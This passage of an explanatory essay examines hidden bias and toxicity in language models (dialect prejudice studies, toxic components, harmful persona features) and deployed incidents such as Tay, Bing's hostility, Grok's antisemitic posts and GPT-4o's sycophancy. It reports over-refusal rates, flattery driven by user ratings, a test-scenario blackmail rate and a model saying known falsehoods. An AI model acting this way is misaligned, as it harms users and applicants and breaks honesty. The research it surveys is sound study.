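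In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a much fuller document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic generally preferred "good values and judgment over strict rules", arguing that a model needs to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it in situations nobody foresaw. It kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as helping with a biological weapons attack, because rules are easier to predict and test.

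This is nearly the opposite of Cheng's argument that models learn prohibitions more reliably than preferences. Stating the reason for a principle against sexist answers can help a model judge cases that the principle alone leaves unclear, but it also gives the model more room to reach the wrong conclusion.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. The model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about that scenario. In related experiments, models that behaved better after such training kept that advantage through later reinforcement learning.

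These results support teaching a model about the constitution, but they don't isolate the benefit of replacing a list with reasons. The stories may have caused much of the improvement, and the comparison was with a model that had no extra training, not one trained on the old list. The fall from 15% to 3% when answers included ethical reasoning is more direct evidence for giving reasons, but those answers may also have been better in other ways.

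Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on the old list and another on the new explanations, using similar amounts of text. They could then compare how often each copy insulted users, refused harmless requests or gave polite but demeaning advice, both in chat and when using tools. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that its training methods might fail as models become more capable.

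## Tests for harm that polite answers may hide

An assistant trained never to insult Black people might still suggest a worse job for someone who writes in a Black American dialect. A test that counts insults would miss this. Researchers disagree about whether training removes harmful tendencies like this one or only suppresses them. They have looked for suppressed tendencies by asking models indirect questions and by examining models' internal activity.

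### Open and indirect questions

People who express no prejudice in a survey may still judge a stranger by their accent. Sociolinguists measure this with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and rate each speaker. Because the message is the same, any difference in the ratings reflects how listeners feel about people who speak each dialect.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "be" to "am". They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such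 as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the original and 0.1% after the translation, the model would associate laziness twice as strongly with the dialect.

They also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because real job applicants don't write matching sentences. The results were similar.

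The 12 models are all old now, ranging from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in the dialect, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the result.

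The dialect also affected decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case on such evidence, so these figures don't predict real verdicts, but they do show that the associations can affect a model's decisions as well as the adjectives it uses to describe speakers.

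Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it. The table shows how favourable the models' associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Answers to open questions became much more favourable, while the small change in the dialect test could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two tests grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, entirely because the open answers improved.

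Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback obscures racism that the model keeps at a deeper level. In an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, they wrote that training teaches models to "conceal" it, which sounds more deliberate. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that common human-feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so nothing in the data would have changed how it treated them. If so, training neither hid nor displaced the prejudice, which did not grow when the open remarks improved.

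### What preference training leaves alone

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training copies of one model, Llama 3 8B, with three preference-training methods. The model's associations with racial groups named in the prompt shifted fairly easily, while its associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern. One of the methods gave a similar result on another model, Mistral.

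However, Llama linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. The study is therefore better evidence that preference training leaves dialect associations unchanged than that those associations are always negative.

Reward models may be part of the reason. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American English. They also often gave such text lower scores than equivalent text in mainstream English. Training an assistant with a reward model like this is unlikely to correct the assistant's own prejudice against the dialect.

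In another experiment, Sun, Mao and colleagues (*Aligned but Blind*, 2025) found more indirect bias in the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had trained as an assistant than in the base version. In the open test, the model rated statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or other negative things. In the indirect test, it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the statements and choose the stereotyped pairing about half the time.

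| Test | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a stereotyped statement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Chose the stereotyped pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant chose the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. Its internal activity suggested that it was treating "black" and "white" as colours, whereas the base model was about as likely to treat them as races as colours. The earlier result may therefore not show that bias moved from open statements to indirect associations.

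Sun and colleagues concluded that the assistant's safety training takes effect only when the model detects that race is involved. In a test on the smaller Llama 3 8B, they replaced its internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt plainly about race, and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. On this account, the assistant gives stereotyped pairings because it fails to detect that the question could concern Black people, not because it is hiding a view about them. Some of the pairings may not be racial, since English has long associated the colour black with bad things. The dialect tests avoid that ambiguity because their questions are about a person.

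### Results from newer models

Newer models still show the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

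| Question | Change in "yes" answers when the text is in African American English |
|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 percentage points |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 |
| Would you hire the writer? | −31 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 |

All 19 models were less favourable to hiring the writer. One could defend this result as a report of what employers conventionally call professional, but that defence doesn't cover judgements of intelligence or anger when the content is identical.

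Names had the opposite effect on hiring. In a separate experiment with short biographies, all 19 models were more willing to hire someone with a typically Black name than someone with a typically White one, by about three percentage points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for names, which auditors often test, but have paid less attention to dialect. An auditor who changed only the names would conclude that the models favour Black applicants.

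Törnberg's texts may exaggerate the penalty for ordinary writing in the dialect, because he inserted its features systematically. Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of such features produced stronger stereotypes. Törnberg also had no versions of the models from before their assistant training, so his experiment shows that the prejudice persists but can't show how training affected it.

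In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate each tweet in the 2,019 original pairs from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The disparities were larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking applicants, than when it rated each separately.

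Naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings even more unequal, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models are more favourable when race is mentioned openly. They had asked about African Americans as a group, while the newer study attached a dialect label to a particular tweet. A model may have learned to speak well of a group without learning to judge its members' writing fairly.

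*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) argues that safety training redirects bias. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on caste, race and other subjects. They report that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it isn't.

Their figures don't consistently support this. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between people from two groups for a position, it refused 22.9% of the time, but every answer it gave was stereotyped. When it completed sentences, a less obvious test, it refused 1.6% of the time, and 57.4% of its answers were stereotyped. Per 100 prompts, that is roughly 77 stereotyped answers on the obvious test and 56 on the subtle one.

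The evidence is more convincing for stereotypes expressed as praise. On fill-in-the-blank questions about caste, the models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones such as "pure". When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group. A model that refuses to call a low-caste person polluted but readily calls a Brahmin pure is still ranking the castes.

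### Finding toxicity inside a model

Indirect questions still test only what a model produces. Researchers can also examine its internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They give the model many toxic and harmless texts and look for a consistent difference between the numbers it computes for the two groups.

Suppose a model's internal activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for toxic texts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), is a direction in that activity. A new text that produced (4.5, 2) would probably be toxic. Steering, which Li, Chen and colleagues used on Olmo-1B, subtracts some of this direction from the activity as the model writes.

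Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with a version of GPT-2 that uses 1,024 such numbers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activity for more than 500,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They used the classifier to find a direction for toxicity, then searched the model for components that pushed its activity in that direction. Some of these components promoted swear words, and others promoted words like "idiots".

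On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.245 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208.

After training, the toxic components were almost unchanged but less active. Suppose a component promotes an insult whenever its input exceeds 1, and a hostile prompt produces an input of 1.5 before training. Training makes small changes to earlier parts of the model that reduce this input to 0.5, so the insult no longer appears. The component would still promote the insult if its input rose above 1 again. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they were able to restore the toxic behaviour.

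The later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that this explained only a small part of the fall in toxicity. The researchers took several models that had not had preference training and set only the toxic components to the activity they would have after it. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall, depending on the model, so most of it must have come from changes elsewhere.

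The reanalysis corrects the account of how training works, but it doesn't show that training erased anything. Thousands of small changes can suppress a behaviour just as a few large ones can. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and its training here was a single narrow exercise, so neither study can settle what happens in a modern assistant.

### Harmful personas

More recent work looks for whole characters instead of toxic words. It began when Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea. Several represented badly behaved characters that the model could imitate, and the most influential was a "toxic persona".

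The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. Further training on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the bad behaviour, even when the data was unrelated to safety. The feature could also serve as an early warning, because it sometimes showed that a training procedure was making a model worse before tests of the model's answers did.

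*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time, while adjusting features returned badly behaved models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

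Anthropic's version of this approach uses what it calls persona vectors. Lambert explains that researchers need only a description of a trait to extract its vector. They collect answers that display the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the model's average activity for the second group from its average for the first. Developers can subtract the vector while the model is running to suppress the trait, or monitor how active the vector is.

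Anthropic also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the model. In Anthropic's tests, models trained this way picked up less of the trait from bad training data, and lost less general ability than models in which Anthropic suppressed the trait after training.

Subtracting a vector from a running model suppresses the trait, which can return as soon as the subtraction stops. Adding the vector during training is closer to prevention, because it keeps new training from strengthening the trait, though it doesn't remove any tendency the model already had.

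### Does a hidden tendency matter?

A tendency that never affects what an assistant does may harm nobody, which is one reply to the idea that polite answers mask a model's real character. A player who knows every slur but never types one isn't abusive. An assistant likewise needs some internal representation of abuse to recognise it in a user's message or to write a convincing villain. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a clearer representation of toxicity made a model easier to detoxify.

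An internal trace also doesn't prove that a model is disposed to act on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the patterns behind harmful personas exist before any harmful training. If well-behaved models contain these patterns, finding one in a particular assistant doesn't show that the assistant is dangerous.

Indirect tests can also measure word associations instead of attitudes. Psychologists similarly disagree about the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Some think it reveals unconscious prejudice, while others think it mostly reflects which words people have often encountered together.

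In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used a version of this test for models, covering 15 stereotypes. A score of 1 means that every pairing was stereotyped, and 0 means no bias. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 when it answered immediately but 0.18 when it reasoned first. OpenAI's models showed a similar difference, though that comparison was between two separate models. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. If one model's score can fall by more than two-thirds when it reasons, the higher score is poor evidence of a fixed underlying character, though it may still be good evidence of how the model behaves when it answers without reasoning.

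Some of the measured bias may come from unfamiliar text. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how ten open models associated dialects with words about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative words than standard American English. But as potential roommates, speakers of Nigerian Pidgin became more strongly associated with both "loud" and "quiet", which can't both belong to one stereotype. The researchers also replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue, and found that the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these preferences. They therefore rely on the pattern of particular words, such as "corrupt" and "foreign" for Nigerian Pidgin, rather than the size of the effects. They also acknowledge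 that probability scores like theirs have only weakly predicted bias in actual applications.

These replies work better for toxic components than for dialect prejudice. A GPT-2 component that never becomes active doesn't produce insults. But the models Törnberg tested openly gave lower hiring ratings to people who wrote in African American English. An employer who used those ratings would harm applicants, whether or not the model has anything we could call an attitude. The ratings show this harm, but a developer who checks only for rude language would miss it.

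Inactive tendencies can also become active. Businesses often train models further, and the work on personas shows that narrow training can strengthen a harmful character that was already present. Calling a tendency "never expressed" therefore means claiming that it won't appear under any training or use the model is likely to encounter, which is much harder to establish than good behaviour in today's chat.

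### Telling suppression from removal

If training has removed a tendency, that tendency should also disappear from tasks the training did not cover. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the disparity on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. The model had apparently become fairer in one kind of task without losing the prejudice.

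Researchers would need to test whether a toxic pattern inside the model affects its behaviour, as well as whether the pattern is present. They could strengthen the pattern and see whether harmful behaviour returns. They would also have to push the model equally hard in random directions, because any large enough disturbance can make a model behave strangely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses matched random controls for this reason. If strengthening the supposed toxic pattern had no more effect than a random push, that pattern would no longer be driving the behaviour, though another might have taken its place.

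The speed of relearning is further evidence of whether detoxification removed a model's ability to write abuse or only hid it. Suppose a model that has never seen abusive text needs 10,000 examples before it writes abuse fluently, while a detoxified model needs only 200. The detoxified model must have kept most of what it knew. If both needed about 10,000, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ability had been removed.

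*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this idea. The researchers regard most current training as suppressing output, so they tried to erase the model's internal differences between toxic and harmless text. In a small version of GPT-2, this cut the average toxicity score on a standard set of prompts from 0.51 to 0.19, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They report that the method resisted relearning better than methods that only change a model's output. But a model that could no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might also fail to notice when a user was being abused, so developers of assistants may not want to erase the difference completely, even if they can.

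## What deployed assistants have shown

Training experiments use prompts that researchers choose, but the public tries things researchers never thought of. Several companies have had to withdraw, limit or repair a chat assistant after it abused or flattered people in ordinary use. Most of what we know about these failures comes from the companies responsible. Their statements are good evidence of what they changed, but weaker evidence of why the failures happened.

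### Microsoft withdraws Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant for people aged 18 to 24. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, as the BBC's *Tay* reported. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* quotes the company's explanation that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability.

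A game company would have suspended the attackers. Microsoft could not suspend them because another company ran Twitter, so it took Tay offline. This was the strictest restriction possible, and it stopped Tay's offensive tweets completely, because a chatbot can't open a spare account as a banned player can. It also ended every harmless conversation. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and Microsoft did not say how many were offensive. If 1,000 were, about 99% of the tweets were harmless.

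### Bing's turn limit

Microsoft tried a milder restriction in February 2023, after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Bing told a user it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that the user was a journalist. *Bing Unbound* also describes how Bing told a New York Times reporter that he and his wife did not love each other, and claimed to The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams.

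User ratings gave little sign of this. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were positive. Rare failures barely change such an average. If one conversation in 1,000 turned hostile and every affected user gave a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Microsoft traced the strange replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the user's tone. Abuse spreads similarly between players, although the model was continuing a pattern in the text rather than getting angry.

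On 17 February, Microsoft limited all Bing chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and Bing cleared the earlier conversation, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Unlike League's message quota, the limit also applied to people who had caused no trouble.

Clearing the conversation hid bad replies and also helped prevent new ones. If the model became hostile by copying 15 hostile questions, a limit of five questions removed most of what it was copying, even though the model itself stayed the same.

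The limit also cut off useful conversations. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures don't cover conversations of intermediate length. The limit cut a ten-question discussion in half, although Microsoft had linked trouble only to longer ones.

Users asked for longer chats. Microsoft replied in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that it had acted on only a "handful of cases", and that its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. Five days after imposing its chat limit, the company raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. In April it began releasing an update meant mainly to reduce how often Bing refused to engage, according to OnMSFT's *With latest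 update, Bing Chat should refuse to engage less often* (2023). By June the limit was 30 turns per session, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

Thirty turns is twice the length at which the trouble began, so Microsoft must have come to rely on something else, such as further training or different instructions, or have accepted more risk. It does not appear to have published the rate of hostile replies before or after any of these changes, so we can't tell how much the limit helped.

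### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and mocked a Jewish surname while replying to users about a post on children killed by floods in Texas (TIME, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

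xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Dataconomy's *xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic and violent posts* (2025) adds that Grok had mirrored the tone and context of those posts, which overrode its safety rules. Its instructions also told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, as TIME reported. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

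xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, removed the code and reworked the system around it, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. xAI did not respond when PolitiFact (2025) asked what steps it was taking against hate speech, so outsiders had no way to judge the measure.

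Users could still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen. Neither the freeze nor the filter on public posts, as xAI described it, would have stopped similar replies in private chats. Removing the faulty code was more likely to help with both public posts and private chats. Meanwhile, a Turkish court ordered a ban on access to Grok after it reportedly insulted President Erdoğan and the country's founder, Atatürk.

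xAI said the fault was independent of the language model. If so, different text placed in front of the same model was enough to make it write antisemitic replies. Lee, Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2, whose training had bypassed its ability to write toxic text without removing it. But xAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, since faulty code is easier to replace than a model. Grok's own posts had blamed "an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact, which contradicts the company. An assistant's account of its own failure is more generated text, and is poor evidence of the cause.

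In May 2025, two months before the July posts, Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. It also repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which was later blamed on a rogue employee. Any repairs xAI made that May did not prevent the later posts.

### Conversations that Claude can end

The restrictions on Tay, Bing and Grok limited what an assistant could say, but in August 2025 Anthropic introduced one that limits the user. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that Claude may end a conversation when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to end the conversation if someone may be about to harm themselves or others.

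Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case models have welfare that abuse could harm, though it remains highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could.

The feature is a very mild form of moderation. The user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. It resembles one player muting another for the rest of a match, because the abuser loses that conversation but keeps the account. Having to start again might stop someone who has lost their temper, but it would hardly slow down a person determined to continue, who doesn't need to find a new target.

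Anthropic does not appear to have published how often Claude ends conversations or what users do next. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). That was a single attempt, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature.

### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

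The best-documented failure of a reward involved flattery instead of abuse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, which score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward favoured flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together also weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

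An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 1 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. Both kinds of answer are equally common before training, and β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.2. The formula for preference training then gives these results.

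| Weight on user ratings | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 60% |

When user ratings have a weight of 30%, the candid answer still earns the higher reward, but flattery is more than twice as common as it would be without them. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss this increase.

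OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem partly because none of them measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. Its other tests of behaviour looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one, and they seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem in training.

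Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the figures were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when user comparisons looked good.

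OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company thought each change might have contributed. Isolating the effect of the user ratings would have required comparing the model with one trained the same way but without them, and OpenAI reported no such comparison. Still, Shapira and colleagues' analysis of reward models suggests that a reward favouring agreement would lead to flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became more sycophantic without user ratings, so ratings aren't the only possible cause.

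### Thumbs-up ratings and honours

Users who give a thumbs-up to flattery or agreement reward the fault itself, which pushes the assistant in the wrong direction. Players who honour a teammate for skill also reward something other than courtesy, but they do less damage. Their honours make the signal noisier without giving the teammate a reason to be ruder.

Timing makes this worse. A League player gives an honour after the match, knowing how it went, but a ChatGPT user can rate advice about quitting a job seconds after reading it, before finding out whether it was any good. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

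Ratings also leave out people outside the conversation. A player insulted by a teammate can withhold an honour, but when someone asks an assistant for an insult about Jews and gets one, the person rating the answer is the one who wanted it. A company that relied on user ratings could teach its assistant to be courteous to users and abusive about everyone else. Vrettis's players in Overwatch 2 have a weaker version of this incentive, because they can earn endorsements only from their own team.

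Bing, Grok and GPT-4o had a similar fault, if their makers' explanations are right. Bing reflected users' hostility, Grok mirrored extremist posts, and GPT-4o agreed with people who were angry or mistaken. Training an assistant to please the user would not correct this and might make it worse. The assistant needs to be rewarded for staying civil and truthful when the user is neither.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI thinks the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they did not want to hear, so penalties based on ratings can discourage candour too.

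### Rates in recent system cards

Companies publish their test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Claude's system cards show very low rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, gave a harmless response to 99.78% of harmful requests. It refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

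When scores are this close to 100%, a small drop can mean a large proportional increase in harmful responses. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of harmful responses therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

Later cards from 2026 report few needless refusals but mixed results on harm. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal among recent models, so a developer can do well on both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again found little over-refusal, but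 Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Anthropic relied partly on standing instructions to make up for these weaknesses. Updates to the instructions on claude.ai, its own website, largely dealt with the problems it had found in June, and its safety instructions there again improved the handling of harmful requests in September. Businesses that build products on the model do not automatically get those instructions, so the same harm could still occur in their products.

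The September over-refusal results also leave out some of the blocking that users experience. Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos 5.1, but the public uses Fable 5.1, which is the same model with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. The company says the cybersecurity filters still block some harmless requests as a precaution.

These overall rates combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often Claude insults anyone or writes hate speech. They also don't measure sycophancy, but the September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more willing to say something it knew was false when its standing instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. This tendency to please the business that wrote the instructions may or may not extend to users.

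OpenAI's recent system cards are organised around safe completions, a method that rewards answers for being both safe and useful. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both report tests of this method on "challenging prompts" and tests for factual errors on cases that users had flagged. The Astra card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, although tests under other headings may cover it.

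Each company chooses its own prompts and decides what counts as a bad answer, so we can't use their scores to rank Claude, GPT and Gemini. The way a company presents its results can also mislead. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, argued that Anthropic had reported declines in safety without drawing attention to them, under a reassuring headline. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and described the problem as industry-wide.

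Some of the most serious concerns of 2026 did not involve speech. In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Incidents without a denominator

To turn incidents into a rate, we have to divide them by the number of answers the assistant gave, which companies rarely publish. Grok's 100 repetitions of a trope in an hour would be 5% of its replies if it wrote 2,000 in that hour, but 0.2% if it wrote 50,000.

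An assistant with more incidents can be the safer one if it gives far more answers, so incident counts alone are not enough to compare assistants. Suppose one assistant gives ten million answers a day and abuses someone once in a million answers, while another gives 100,000 a day and abuses someone once in 50,000. The first produces ten abusive answers a day and the second only two, although each answer from the second is 20 times as likely to be abusive.

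Publicity distorts the record further. Tay and Grok posted where anyone could see and copy their replies, while most conversations with assistants are private. Journalists also look for striking failures. An assistant that praises Hitler makes a better story than one that politely gives lower hiring ratings to people who write in African American English, and those applicants may never find out. GPT-4o's flattery was mild by comparison, but many people could notice the change at once, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

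Incidents can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody had tested for. Microsoft learned from the public that long conversations could go wrong, and OpenAI learned that its tests did not cover flattery. One case can show that a failure is possible, but judging whether a restriction or a new reward has made it less common requires measuring how often it happens.

### How company tests differ from ordinary use

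System cards do report error rates, but their test prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 99.78%, for example, is for requests that Anthropic had selected as harmful. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests were harmful and one in 20 were harmless but sensitive, a million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 sensitive ones. At the tested error rates, the model would give a bad answer to about two of the harmful requests and refuse 115 of the sensitive ones. Needless refusals would be about 50 times as common as harmful answers, even though the two error rates are almost the same. A different mix of requests could reverse this result.

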